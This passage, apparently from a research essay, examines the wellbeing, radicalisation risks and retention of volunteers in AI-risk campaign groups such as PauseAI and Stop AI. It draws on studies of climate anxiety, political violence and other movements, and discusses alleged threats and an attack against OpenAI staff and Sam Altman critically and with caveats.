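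Researchers know more about whether taking action helps. In the most often cited study, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 284 American adults aged 18 to 35, according to *Exploring eco-anxiety among women amid climate-induced heat*. They asked about climate anxiety, symptoms of depression, and what people did about climate change. Such action can be individual, such as recycling, or collective, such as joining a campaign.

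Climate anxiety that disturbed people's thoughts and emotions was linked to more symptoms of depression among those who did little collective action, but the link was weaker among those who did more. Individual action made no such difference, according to *Climate Change Impacts on Mental Health Will Lead to Increased Digitization*. Sarah Lowe, one of the researchers, suggests in Medical Xpress (2022) that collective action weakens the link because it brings like-minded students together, so they can talk through their feelings and are less likely to feel hopeless or isolated.

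This result is encouraging for campaign groups, but a selection effect could explain it. Depression leaves people with less energy and makes them withdraw from others, so anxious students who are also depressed may be less likely to attend meetings than equally anxious students who aren't. Activism would then seem to protect against depression even if it had no effect.

In a better study, *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (November 2026), Thompson, Curtin and colleagues surveyed 241 people in Britain aged 16 to 35 three times over a year. Some were environmental activists or volunteers, and the rest came from the general population.

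At the start, the activists and volunteers had higher wellbeing than the others but also more distress about climate change. Over the next six months, compared with people who had started with similar scores, they gained in wellbeing, hope and social connection, and their general symptoms of anxiety and depression fell. Their distress about climate change rose by about 5 points. By the end of the year, some of the gain in wellbeing remained, and their distress about climate change was roughly 9 points below its starting level, though the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 15 points below.

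So a person's general mood can improve while their fear of the specific danger gets worse. If the same is true of AI, a new volunteer might feel less lonely within months but also read more alarming news and sleep badly because of it. An organiser who warned newcomers about this might keep some from deciding that campaigning doesn't suit them.

This is stronger evidence than the single survey by Schwartz and colleagues, but it doesn't prove that action caused the changes. Participants put themselves in the activist or volunteer group, and many had presumably been active before the study began. Thompson and colleagues adjusted for income, education and other differences, but couldn't adjust for everything that leads a person to volunteer. Participants also valued their connection with nature, and handing out leaflets about AI doesn't offer that the way planting trees does.

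Only random assignment would settle the matter. Researchers have run randomised trials on climate anxiety, but they tested simpler interventions than joining a group. In *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, a short positive video did not make adolescents less anxious about the climate. That result is good evidence about the video but almost no evidence about groups. Researchers can't force anyone to become an activist, but they could randomly choose which interested people get a personal invitation to a chapter, then follow everyone for a year.

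### When action wears people out

Campaigners often tell frightened people that doing something will make them feel better. Some of Greenberg's survey respondents said their anxiety did fall once they began concrete work, and a few complained that the survey gave them no way to report that the work had improved their mental health. Greenberg compares this effect to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people resume activities they used to value, even if they expect to get nothing out of them. He says the treatment works well and doesn't require people to decide first whether life has meaning.

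But in the same survey, 59% reported burnout. One respondent "swung between being frantic and anxious" and being too burnt out to do much. These findings are compatible, since a person who feels helpless may gain a great deal from two hours of campaigning a week and much less from another twenty. Laiba Rehman, the student who volunteers for PauseAI, has taken a great deal of action and is still distressed.

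Evidence from environmental activism also suggests that heavy involvement can harm wellbeing. *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* found that the more engaged activists were more confident that they could make a difference, but also worried more and had poorer mental health than less engaged people. Thompson and colleagues, however, found higher wellbeing among the activists and volunteers they studied. The results may differ because of how much people did or the kind of work they did, since Thompson's British study included volunteers who looked after local environments. Distress may also have led the Italians to activism, rather than the reverse.

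Taking action may therefore relieve distress for a worried person who has been doing nothing, especially if they act with others, but it is much less likely to help an exhausted organiser who has to run another event for their chapter.

Groups can make burnout more likely without meaning to. Greenberg warns that when a community admires hard work, members may compete to push themselves hardest. A chapter that praises only its busiest volunteer teaches the others to expect the same of themselves. Guilt adds to the pressure, because there is always more to do about a threat to everyone alive. One respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough".

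Constantly checking the news is another hazard. Greenberg has a friend who is afraid of flying and obsessively checks the weather before each flight. The friend flies often but remains just as afraid, because each safe landing seems to prove that the checking worked. People who read every alarming post about AI may be doing something similar, and a busy chat server makes it easy. Greenberg's solution is a service that sends him one news story a day. A chapter could ask one member to write a weekly summary, so the others can stop checking the news without fearing they'll miss something important.

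Many of the survey's respondents advised newcomers to act on early signs, such as poor sleep or fading motivation, rather than wait until they collapse. This is easier in a group where someone else can run the next meeting. An organiser with no deputy may keep working while exhausted because stopping would end the group.

Chapters could also find out how often campaigning harms people by asking former volunteers why they left, because a survey of current members will miss anyone who became too exhausted to stay.

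## When groups break down or members turn to violence

Most volunteers who reach breaking point harm nobody else. They stop answering messages, and someone else may take over their work. But since November 2025, police have searched for one man and arrested another over alleged threats or violence against people at OpenAI. The first had co-founded a campaign group, and the second had posted on the forums of two such groups. As of the latest reports, neither had been convicted of a violent crime.

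### Sam Kirchner's break with Stop AI

Stop AI is a small group that wants a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after taking part in PauseAI, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). They wanted to break the law peacefully, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says she "kicked them out" for that reason. KQED describes Stop AI as mostly a few people who had lived together in a house in West Oakland. In February 2025, members chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut and sat in front of them until police removed some of the protesters.

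Members say the trouble began on Sunday 16 November 2025, when Kirchner argued with the others about the wording for a demonstration and walked out. That evening he demanded that Matthew Hall, the group's newly elected leader, give him access to its money. Hall says that he refused and that Kirchner punched him several times in the head. Kirchner later apologised, but Hall says he also declared that he was finished with nonviolence. Members say they then rang the police and nothing came of the call.

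City Journal reports that Kirchner wanted the money for a weapon, but Stop AI's statement says only that the victim feared Kirchner might get one.

Stop AI expelled Kirchner. Members were still in contact with him on Thursday evening and did not think he was an immediate threat. On Friday he missed a court hearing over the blockades, and they found his home unlocked and empty. They warned the police again and alerted security staff at the major AI companies, then named him publicly the next day. WIRED reports that police received a 911 call that Friday about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices, and that the company told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to "murder people". A senior member of OpenAI's security team saw no sign of "active threat activity", and Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat.

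A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he had missed the hearing, not because of the alleged assault or threats. He was still missing in mid-April 2026, so no court had tested those allegations.

The group acted responsibly when it kept the money from him, expelled him and warned the people he might hurt. Its response was weakest in the middle of that week, when it dealt privately with someone who had allegedly just attacked a colleague and renounced nonviolence. Closer contact might have revealed sooner that he was missing, though members couldn't have made him stay.

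The episode frightened OpenAI's employees, and Hall went to hospital to be checked for a concussion. SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* describes Hall spending two and a half weeks looking for Kirchner, worried that he might hurt himself or someone else. Stop AI had subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify at the blockade trial. Members say the court voided the subpoena because Kirchner failed to appear.

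Kirchner's co-defendant in the blockade case, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, went to jail in August 2026 after a jury rejected the argument that fear of AI justified breaking the law. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) gives her sentence as 14 days, while IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) gives seven. She had blocked a door and hurt nobody, so her case was one of civil disobedience rather than political violence.

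### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on Friday 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. He had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Authorities allege he travelled to California to kill Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported for the Associated Press that court documents cite his writing about "our impending extinction".

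A judge ordered the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home held without bail, according to Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder*. His public defender calls the case "a property crime at best" and says the defendant was in an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* that he pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges. The Wall Street Journal passages in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) show no verdict by July.

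Two campaign groups had contact with him online. PauseAI, the international federation, says he joined its public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Some months before the attack, he introduced himself on Stop AI's public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting.

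Neither group says in its account that it alerted anyone before the attack. Someone planning to hand out leaflets could have written the December message, so it would be unfair to expect a moderator to read it as a threat. The question on Stop AI's forum was a stronger warning sign. A ban was a reasonable response, but a moderator could also have asked him privately why he wanted to know. Each group had one of the two messages, and even someone who had read both would have had very little to give the police.

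Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore, who was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with Congress, had to answer questions about the firebomb. Stop AI members also worried about being associated with the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

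### The argument that doom radicalises people

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has followed these groups for years, makes the critics' case most fully in the Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. She argues that almost any action can look like a small sacrifice to people who believe everyone is about to die, and that ordinary deterrents stop working on them. Kirchner said on a podcast in 2024 that "your criminal record doesn't matter" if extinction is a few years away. Weiss-Blatt thinks young, anxious followers can draw violent conclusions from such talk even when no leader calls for violence.

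City Journal also points to the influence of the group, describing a disaffected young man, sure of his own righteousness, in a community that "keeps ratcheting up the moral stakes". The article credits Stop AI with refusing to look the other way when he became dangerous.

Stop AI's problems went beyond one man's behavior in a single week. In September 2024 Reichstadter, one of its founders, wrote that if people treated AI developers with precautions proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". The group says it removed him in 2025, but he took part in its blockades for months after writing this. Tolerating such a statement from a founder makes a group's promise of nonviolence less believable to outsiders and to its own angriest members.

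The groups reply that they forbid violence, expelled or never admitted the men concerned, and in Kirchner's case raised the alarm themselves. This answers the charge that they approved of violence, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that they influenced the men, because people can absorb ideas from a server without joining a group. The men may also have been frightened already, since frightened people seek out such servers. Moreno-Gama's lawyers point to a mental health crisis, which could have played a part alongside a fear of extinction.

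The two cases also differ in how much close community was involved. Moreno-Gama had hardly any ties to either group, as far as their accounts show, so loyalty to fellow members is an unlikely cause. Kirchner did live and campaign among close allies, but the crisis came after they had elected a new leader who wanted a more hopeful message. His allies noticed the danger because they knew Kirchner well, and they may have been holding him back.

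Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is easy to confuse people who want regulation with people who would destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring their concerns can cause resentment and, at the margins, extreme behaviour. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that nonviolent campaigns matter more after the attack because they "give people something other than violence to do". Her argument is plausible, but neither case tests it.

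### What research on political violence adds

Extreme beliefs are a poor guide to who will become violent. In *Understanding political radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) treat radical opinion and radical action as separate processes, because the great majority of people with radical opinions never act on them. AI-risk activists seem to fit this pattern. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) finds a gap between how urgent they think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Even the drastic measures are mostly peaceful. On 2 December 2026, for example, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, a protest that mainly endangered his own health.

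Group loyalty can still matter a great deal. *Social Movements, Political Violence, and the State* (Della Porta, 1995) describes how small, violent left-wing groups in Italy and Germany grew out of much larger peaceful movements. Friends often joined these groups together. Once a group went underground, its members lost touch with people who might have challenged them and came to depend on each other. Stop AI, by contrast, held elections, advertised its protests and argued its case in court.

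This research gives some reason to question PauseAI US's decision to exclude the people who wanted to break the law. The decision protected the organisation's reputation and its other volunteers, but it also concentrated the people most impatient with lawful protest in a smaller group. If they had stayed, they might have become more moderate, or they might have made PauseAI US more willing to break the law.

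*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists. Many but not all were socially isolated, and in most cases other people knew beforehand about the attacker's grievance, extremist views or violent intentions. A friend or fellow volunteer may therefore have the best chance of noticing warning signs. The study covered only people who became terrorists, so it can't show how many others talked the same way but never turned to violence.

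The two AI cases can't give a meaningful rate of violence. Stop AI once had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. Kirchner's alleged assault gives a rate of about 5% among those 19 people. Counting both men among the roughly 100 million American adults who are very concerned about AI threatening human survival gives a rate of one in 50 million. Neither figure is useful, because the first is for a group chosen after something went wrong in it and the second includes people who have never taken part in a campaign.

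Even with an agreed population, two incidents are too few to give a precise rate. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, two in a given period is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.2 to about 7 per period. Critics would also need to show that the rate is higher than among similar people who don't fear extinction. Some violence over AI has motives other than fear of extinction. In April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note that read "no data centers", according to Slashdot.

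### Safeguards

PauseAI US relies mainly on rules and vetting. Volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers check protest signs and reject any that hint at violence, for instance by showing blood, and one volunteer makes sure the protest doesn't block the pavement. PauseAI's federation uses its code of conduct for the same purpose. Such rules make expectations clear and give a group grounds to expel someone. But they apply only to people who go through the process, and Moreno-Gama never did.

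Screening everyone more closely would flag many harmless people. Suppose 10,000 people use a forum and one of them will become violent. A screening method that has a 90% chance of catching that person and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 100 harmless people. Moderators would do better to respond to conduct, such as an assault or a question about violence, than to gloomy opinions, which are normal on these forums.

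Nonviolence training goes further than a signed commitment because people practise. Before the Nashville sit-ins of 1960, civil rights volunteers acted out scenes in which colleagues insulted and shoved them, so that they could stay calm when strangers did the same. This prepares people well for a hostile crowd, but it may do less for someone who is alone and has stopped believing that peaceful protest works.

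Control of money was the safeguard that most clearly worked in November 2025, since Kirchner didn't get any. But it depended on Hall's refusal, and Hall says he was hit in the head several times for refusing. If a group's bank requires two people to approve each payment, no member can hand over the money alone, so there is less reason to threaten one.

A plan for members in crisis would have helped Stop AI most. Its members had to decide within days whether to expel a friend, whom to warn and how to keep an eye on him. A group could settle much of this in advance. Expulsion protects the other members but can cut someone off when they are most desperate, so the group could choose two people to stay in touch with anyone it expels. It could also agree when to ring a crisis line and when to ring the police. The plan should set a high bar for involving the police, because members who fear being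 reported for despair will hide it.

Neither PauseAI US nor Stop AI has offered evidence that its safeguards prevent violence. This would be hard to show, because a chapter of 30 people will almost certainly go years without an attack whether it has safeguards or not. Schools have come closer to a proper test. In a randomised trial in 40 American schools, Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) tested a procedure for assessing students who had made threats. Students in schools that used it were more likely to receive counselling and less likely to get a long suspension. The trial measured how schools responded to threats, not whether violence fell, and schools have trained staff and legal authority that a volunteer chapter lacks.

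## What studies of other movements show about lasting participation

AI-risk groups lose far more people after a single march or leafleting session than through a crisis like Kirchner's, which is rare. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows AI-risk volunteers from their first action to later ones, so the evidence on what keeps people involved comes from other movements.

Some of the evidence on lasting participation shows cause much better than the rest. A randomised experiment can separate a group's effect on its members from differences in who chooses to join. A natural experiment uses a chance event, such as the weather, in place of random assignment, and works only if that event affects the outcome solely through the factor being studied. Comparisons between chapters are weaker evidence of cause, and interviews with long-serving activists are weaker still, although they can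 suggest explanations that nobody has thought of testing.

### Students paid to count a crowd in Hong Kong

Until recently, people in Hong Kong marched every 1 July to demand political rights from the Chinese government. The marches of 2017 and 2018 were legal and peaceful, and each drew around 50,000 people. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021) uses these two marches to test whether attending one protest makes someone more likely to attend the next.

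In June 2017 the researchers surveyed students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They offered a random selection HK$350, about US$45, to spend five minutes at the coming march gathering information about the size of the crowd. They paid for the counting rather than for marching because students who would march for cash might be quite unlike ordinary protesters. They offered another random selection a similar sum to report on crowds in metro stations a week later, to check whether the money alone changed anything, and it didn't seem to. The analysis covers the 849 students who completed every survey.

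The offer raised attendance in 2017 by about 10 percentage points, from a base of just over 1%. In 2018 nobody received an offer, yet attendance was still about 5 points higher among the students who had received one the year before. So roughly half of the extra marchers came back without payment. That is slightly above the usual rate in the researchers' surveys since 2014, in which between 24% and 43% of students who marched in one year marched again in the next.

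The researchers also divided the participants into 98 groups, mostly students in the same subject and year, and varied the share of each group that received the offer.

| Share of the group that received the offer | Effect of the offer on attendance in 2017 | Effect on attendance in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| One student at most | +13.3 points | −3.3 points |
| Half | +10.5 points | +2.9 points |
| Three quarters | +10.5 points | +8.4 points |

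Classmates made no clear difference to whether a student went to the first march, though the figure of 13.3 is imprecise because it comes from very few students. Classmates did make a large difference to whether students returned a year later. Many students whose classmates had also received the offer came back, while those who had gone more or less alone were no more likely to return than if they had never received it.

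Friendship is the most likely explanation. Students in the groups with many offers more often reported new or closer friendships with politically active people. They were also much more likely to carry out their plans. In the groups where three-quarters of students received the offer, over 40% of those who received it and intended to march in 2018 did so, the highest rate in the study. Bursztyn and colleagues found little sign that the students' political views had changed, though their measures were too noisy to rule out a change.

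Only about 38 of the 849 students marched in 2018, so the result could have been considerably different if a dozen students had decided differently. Students reported their own attendance that year. The researchers asked about friendships after the 2018 march, so some friendships may have begun there, in which case they can't explain why people went. Still, this is the only experiment here that randomly varied both a person's first protest and the company they had, then followed up a year later.

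Other people's participation can also discourage someone from taking part. In an earlier experiment at the same university, some of the same researchers told students how many others planned to protest. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, presumably because they felt less needed. *Political Activists as Free-Riders* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) reports similar behaviour among supporters of a European political party during an election campaign.

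These results fit together if a large crowd of strangers makes one more person unnecessary, while going with friends makes a march more enjoyable and easier to get to. An AI-risk chapter might therefore do better to tell a newcomer which people from the last meeting are coming than to announce that hundreds have signed up. It could also make sure that people who come alone to their first protest meet someone there.

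### Messages that sound like a relationship

*The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (Han, 2016) reports three field experiments with an American group campaigning for healthcare reform. They tested whether people do more for an organisation that treats them like someone it knows.

In the first experiment, the group emailed its 3,750 members and asked them to sign a pledge. According to Porter Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, 3.7% of those who got a standard message signed. When the email also thanked members for sharing their views in the past, 8.9% signed, and when it quoted a member's own words from an earlier survey, 11.0% did. If the three sets of members were equal in size, the email with the quote brought in about 137 signatures and the standard one about 46.

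In the second experiment, new members were asked to recruit three other people. Those whose email mentioned that they had just joined were three times as likely to recruit someone, according to Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on how relationships improve mobilisation*.

The third is the most relevant to lasting participation because everyone in it had already been to an event. Callers invited them all to another, but first asked some of them what they thought of the last event, what it had achieved for them and how the organisers could improve it. In both summaries, this conversation at least tripled attendance, but the figures differ. Porter Magee gives 11.0% with the conversation and 1.4% without it, while Commons Library gives 42% and 12.5%. One pair of figures may cover everyone on the list and the other only people who answered the phone.

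Han's experiments don't show what a real relationship with an organiser does. Han changed a paragraph in an email or a few questions in a phone call, and most recipients weren't friends with the person contacting them. The Commons Library summary raises the concern that organisers could use such methods as tricks, without building any relationship. Han also measured only single acts soon after the message, so the results don't show who was still active a year later.

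The debriefing call is still easy enough for any chapter to copy. A volunteer could call ten people who came to a first meeting, ask what they thought of it, and invite them to the next. PauseAI's guide already recommends a one-to-one conversation with each new volunteer. Han's result is a reason to have a second one after the volunteer's first event, when they can discuss how it went.

A group's messages can also discourage its supporters. Porter Magee describes two experiments by Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline, who sent climate emails to 101,451 people. Adding a paragraph about how climate change would threaten readers' own health or food made them more concerned about the environment, but it cut the number who signed a petition by 13% and 15%. Levine and Kline think people who picture themselves suffering become less generous with their time and money. A newsletter that mostly describes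 how everyone might die could have the same effect on AI-risk volunteers. But people who joined because they were already frightened may respond differently from petition signers on a general mailing list.

### Rain on the Tea Party

The Tea Party was a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its first large national rallies on 15 April 2009, the income tax filing deadline. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) studied how those rallies affected the movement afterwards.

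Conservative counties would have had both bigger rallies and more Republican votes anyway, so simply comparing counties by rally size would be misleading. The researchers instead compared counties where it rained that Wednesday with counties where it didn't, after accounting for how often it usually rains there in April. Rain roughly halved attendance. If the weather that day had no other connection with local politics, any later difference between wet and dry counties must come from the rallies.

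Dry counties differed from rainy ones on almost everything the researchers measured. By July 2010, dry counties had about 13% more people with organisers' profiles on Tea Party websites. At the next year's tax-day rallies, attendance was about twice as high in places that had been dry in 2009. Residents of dry counties gave about 14% more in 2010 to a political committee linked to the movement. In that November's congressional elections, Republican candidates in dry counties won extra votes equal to 1% of the population, or roughly 12 for every additional protester.

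Madestam and colleagues suggest that people who met at the rallies went on to work together, citing interviews by Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson, who found that strangers who met at rallies often founded local Tea Party groups. The groups kept meeting regularly long after the rally. This resembles the Hong Kong finding about friendship, but the county data can't show whether the same individuals kept coming. A dry county might have had a bigger rally in 2010 because its organisers recruited new people.

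The statistician Andrew Gelman (*When do protests affect policy?*, 2017) criticizes this method because rain falls on whole regions at once. The study covers 2,758 counties, but if a storm soaks most of the East Coast, the hundreds of counties there amount to something closer to one observation. Gelman thinks the true number of independent observations is more like five or ten. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) reports simulations of this problem in which standard tests found a nonexistent effect up to 99% of the time.

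Madestam and colleagues had tried to guard against this by repeating the analysis with rainfall from other days between 1980 and 2008. None of those days produced a cumulative effect as large as that of the actual protest day. This check deals well with the problem of regional storms, but less well with Mellon's objection in *Rain, rain, go away*. Mellon reviewed 289 studies that involve weather and counted 194 potential ways, besides the one a researcher has in mind, for weather to affect outcomes. The method also doesn't work for every protest. Rain failed to predict attendance at the Women's March of January 2017, perhaps because those marchers had different motives or because the rain fell in different places.

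It is plausible that the Tea Party protests won votes, and even Gelman agrees that protests can draw potential supporters further into politics. The estimate of 12 votes per protester is much less certain, and too unreliable for an AI-risk campaign to use in predicting what a march will achieve.

### Chapters that keep people involved

Han's earlier research, for the 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*, looked at whole chapters instead of single messages. Han said in an interview with Good Authority that it covered two national organisations, one working on health and the other on the environment. Within each, she chose pairs of chapters that worked on the same issue in similar communities with similar kinds of people, but where one chapter was much better at getting people involved. She then looked for what that chapter did differently.

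Besides chapters that mobilised or organised, she found "lone wolves". These sought influence by supplying information, such as legal briefs and comments on proposed rules, and hardly needed members. The most successful chapters both mobilised and organised, and they gave members experiences that changed how much they thought they could achieve.

Han compared matched pairs of chapters, which rules out some obvious explanations, such as one chapter having more volunteers because it is in a rich, liberal suburb and the other is in a poor rural county. Subtler differences could still explain the results. One chapter may have had an unusually gifted leader who liked training people and attracted good volunteers, and the volunteers might have stayed for the leader whatever training they got. The 2010 survey of the Sierra Club has the same weakness, but it found a similar pattern across far more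 groups.

Even very active organisations struggled to keep up the slower work of developing people, partly because mobilising has become so easy. Han notes that collecting 1,000 signatures once took weeks of walking the streets, while a well-targeted email can now collect them in hours. An AI-risk group with a tool for emailing politicians faces the same temptation to mobilise people rather than develop them, because it can report thousands of messages sent even if no more people have learned to run a meeting.

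Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign did both on a large scale. By Han's account, 30,000 volunteers led 10,000 neighbourhood teams, which brought 2.2 million people into the campaign. The campaign also had an election date, a famous candidate and a lot of money. Its teams tell us more about how volunteers can share work than about how long they will stay, because most campaign volunteers can stop after polling day.

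### Activism as part of ordinary life

For *Life-Spheres, Networks, and Sustained Participation in Social Movements* (2000), Florence Passy and Marco Giugni interviewed activists who had stayed in a major organisation of the Swiss solidarity movement and others who had left it. The movement campaigns on behalf of people in poorer countries. Passy and Giugni describe a person's life as a set of "spheres", such as work, family, studies and friendships. In their account, people tend to stay if they keep up ties with others in the movement and, above all, if they see their activism as connected with the other spheres of their lives.

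Two volunteers in the same PauseAI chapter may be equally worried about AI but differ in how closely the campaign is tied to the rest of their lives. One might be a teacher who discusses AI with colleagues, sees the campaign as part of protecting pupils, and brings a partner to the chapter's dinners. The other might write software for a firm that sells AI products, never mention the campaign at work, and have to explain at home why they are out every Tuesday evening. Passy and Giugni would expect the second to quit sooner, especially after a new job or a baby leaves fewer free evenings.

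The interviews illustrate this explanation but can't establish it. People who have stayed for twenty years have had time to build their lives around the cause, so the connection between activism and work may be a result of staying as well as a reason for it. Those who left may also remember their commitment as weaker than it was. Interviewing everyone soon after they joined, before anyone knew who would stay, would have been far more convincing.

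Sara Vestergren, John Drury and Eva Hammar Chiriac reviewed research on how protest and activism change the people who take part. Their paper, *The biographical consequences of protest and activism* (2017), sorts nearly twenty reported kinds of change into objective ones, such as changes in marriage, children or career, and subjective ones, such as a new sense of identity, more confidence or more radical views. Among the most familiar findings is that people who take part go on to further activism. If taking part changes what people know, whom they know and how they see themselves, one action could make the next more likely even when nobody organises it.

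Much of this research started with people who were already activists and asked them to look back. McAdam's *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989) offers one of the better comparisons. It reports that, about twenty years after applying to Freedom Summer, people who had gone to Mississippi were still more politically active than those who had withdrawn. They were also less likely to be married and tended to earn less. However, they had closer ties to other activists before they went, which could have kept them active anyway.

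Lasting commitment can therefore make the rest of a person's life harder, and a group that hopes its members will stay for decades should want them to keep their jobs and families. Vestergren, Drury and Hammar Chiriac later studied a Swedish environmental campaign and concluded that participants' new outlook lasted partly because they stayed in touch with each other. Their conclusion agrees with Passy and Giugni's interviews and with the experiment in Hong Kong, and this agreement is the main reason to take the interviews seriously.

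### How many people leave effective altruism

Effective altruists have tried harder than most movements to count the people who leave. Their figures are especially relevant because many AI-risk groups grew out of the same network. The estimates differ widely, largely because they cover different groups of people and use different definitions of leaving.

The lowest figure comes from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* quotes the organisation's 2014 analysis, in which 1.7% of members left each year and another 4.7% went silent (no reply for two years). The organisation estimated that 5.8% of members stopped donating each year. If that rate held steady, about 74% would still be giving after five years. The figure is twelve years old and relies partly on guesses about the silent members.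 It also covers people who had publicly promised to give money, which they could do without attending meetings.

Savoie (2018), in *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, found a much higher rate among his own contacts, with about half drifting away over five years, or around 13% a year. Most of those he talked to had once been very confident that they would stay committed. He saw no single cause, but many had moved from university to work, changed cities, married or had children. Passy and Giugni would expect people to leave at these moments. The estimate comes from one person's memory of people he happened to know, so it may be much too high or much too low.

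Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, reviewed six estimates of dropout and proposed a stricter definition, which counts people as having dropped out only if they have stopped both engaging with the community and doing work it considers valuable. A researcher who avoids meetings but still works on AI safety therefore hasn't dropped out. A campaign chapter would need a different definition, because a sympathetic former member who never attends can't help run a protest.

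Todd focused on the 2,000 or so most engaged people, who are probably the least likely to leave, and assumed that effective altruism would continue in roughly its existing form. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors and was later convicted of fraud. *Updates on community health survey results* reports that trust in some leading effective altruism organisations was slightly lower than in a December 2022 survey, and that 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more than it had. Like other surveys of the movement, it will have missed many people who had already left.

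Estimates from before 2022 can't be applied to later years with much confidence. Participation in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell in 2023 and 2024. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% more people took part in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how many earlier participants stayed.

### Why the exit rate matters so much

A simple calculation shows how recruitment and departures together determine the size of a group. Suppose that a group gains the same number of recruits every month and loses the same fraction of its members. It grows as long as more people join than leave. As it grows, the same fraction comes to mean more people, until departures equal arrivals and the group stops growing. At that point:

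active members = monthly recruits ÷ monthly exit rate

A group that gains 20 recruits a month and loses 5% of its members each month eventually levels off at 400 members (20 ÷ 0.05). If it loses 10% each month, it levels off at 200 (20 ÷ 0.10). These illustrative numbers don't describe any real AI-risk group. The table shows how the group would grow from zero members at each loss rate.

| | 5% leave each month | 10% leave each month |
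|---|---|---|
| Members after one year | 184 | 144 |
| Members after three years | 337 | 195 |
| Members in the long run | 400 | 200 |
| Average length of stay | 20 months | 10 months |

The two groups look fairly similar after a year, when both are growing. By the third year the second has almost stopped growing, though it recruits as many people as before. Its organisers might blame a loss of public interest and spend more on advertising, but to reach 400 members that way they would have to find and train 40 recruits a month instead of 20. For PauseAI, which already has trouble answering everyone who applies, keeping more volunteers may be easier than attracting more.

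In practice, members leave at different rates. Newcomers are usually the most likely to leave, while someone who has come for three years will probably come next month. Suppose half of the 20 monthly recruits never return after their first meeting, and the rest leave at 5% a month. The group then gains 10 lasting recruits a month and settles at 200 members, the same size as if everyone left at 10% a month. A phone call after the first meeting could therefore matter as much as anything the group does for its long-standing members.

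The studies above suggest roughly how fast a group might lose members. A group that kept between 24% and 43% of its members each year, the share of Hong Kong students who marched again, would lose about 7% to 11% a month. With 20 recruits a month, it would settle at between 180 and 290 members. Giving What We Can's annual loss of 5.8% is only about 0.5% a month. At that rate the same group would eventually reach around 4,000 members, though it would need more than a decade to get halfway. Neither figure applies directly to a campaign chapter, because a student can miss one march and return for the next, and a donor can remain a member just by leaving a standing order in place. A chapter that asks members to give up their evenings probably loses them at a rate closer to that of the marchers.

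Some ways of lowering the exit rate aren't worth using. A chapter that makes exhausted people feel guilty about leaving may keep them for a few more months and then lose them for good. If it lets them take a summer off, its membership will dip, but some of them may come back.

### How far AI-risk groups resemble these movements

Communities worried about AI risk most resemble these other movements in how people meet. University AI safety groups recruit students who share courses and year groups, much like the students in Hong Kong, and campaign chapters are semi-independent branches like the ones Han studied. There is no obvious reason for friendship to matter less to people worried about AI than to people worried about democracy or healthcare, so the findings about companionship and personal contact are the most likely to apply.

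Most of the other movements had a grievance that people could see, often close to home. Hong Kong's marchers faced a government that limited their political rights, and the Tea Party's supporters were angry about taxes and bailouts that had already happened. Members of an AI-risk group can't show newcomers the extinction they fear in the way that an environmental group can show them a polluted river. A planned data centre is visible and local, but many of its opponents care about electricity bills and noise, and may stop campaigning once the developer withdraws.

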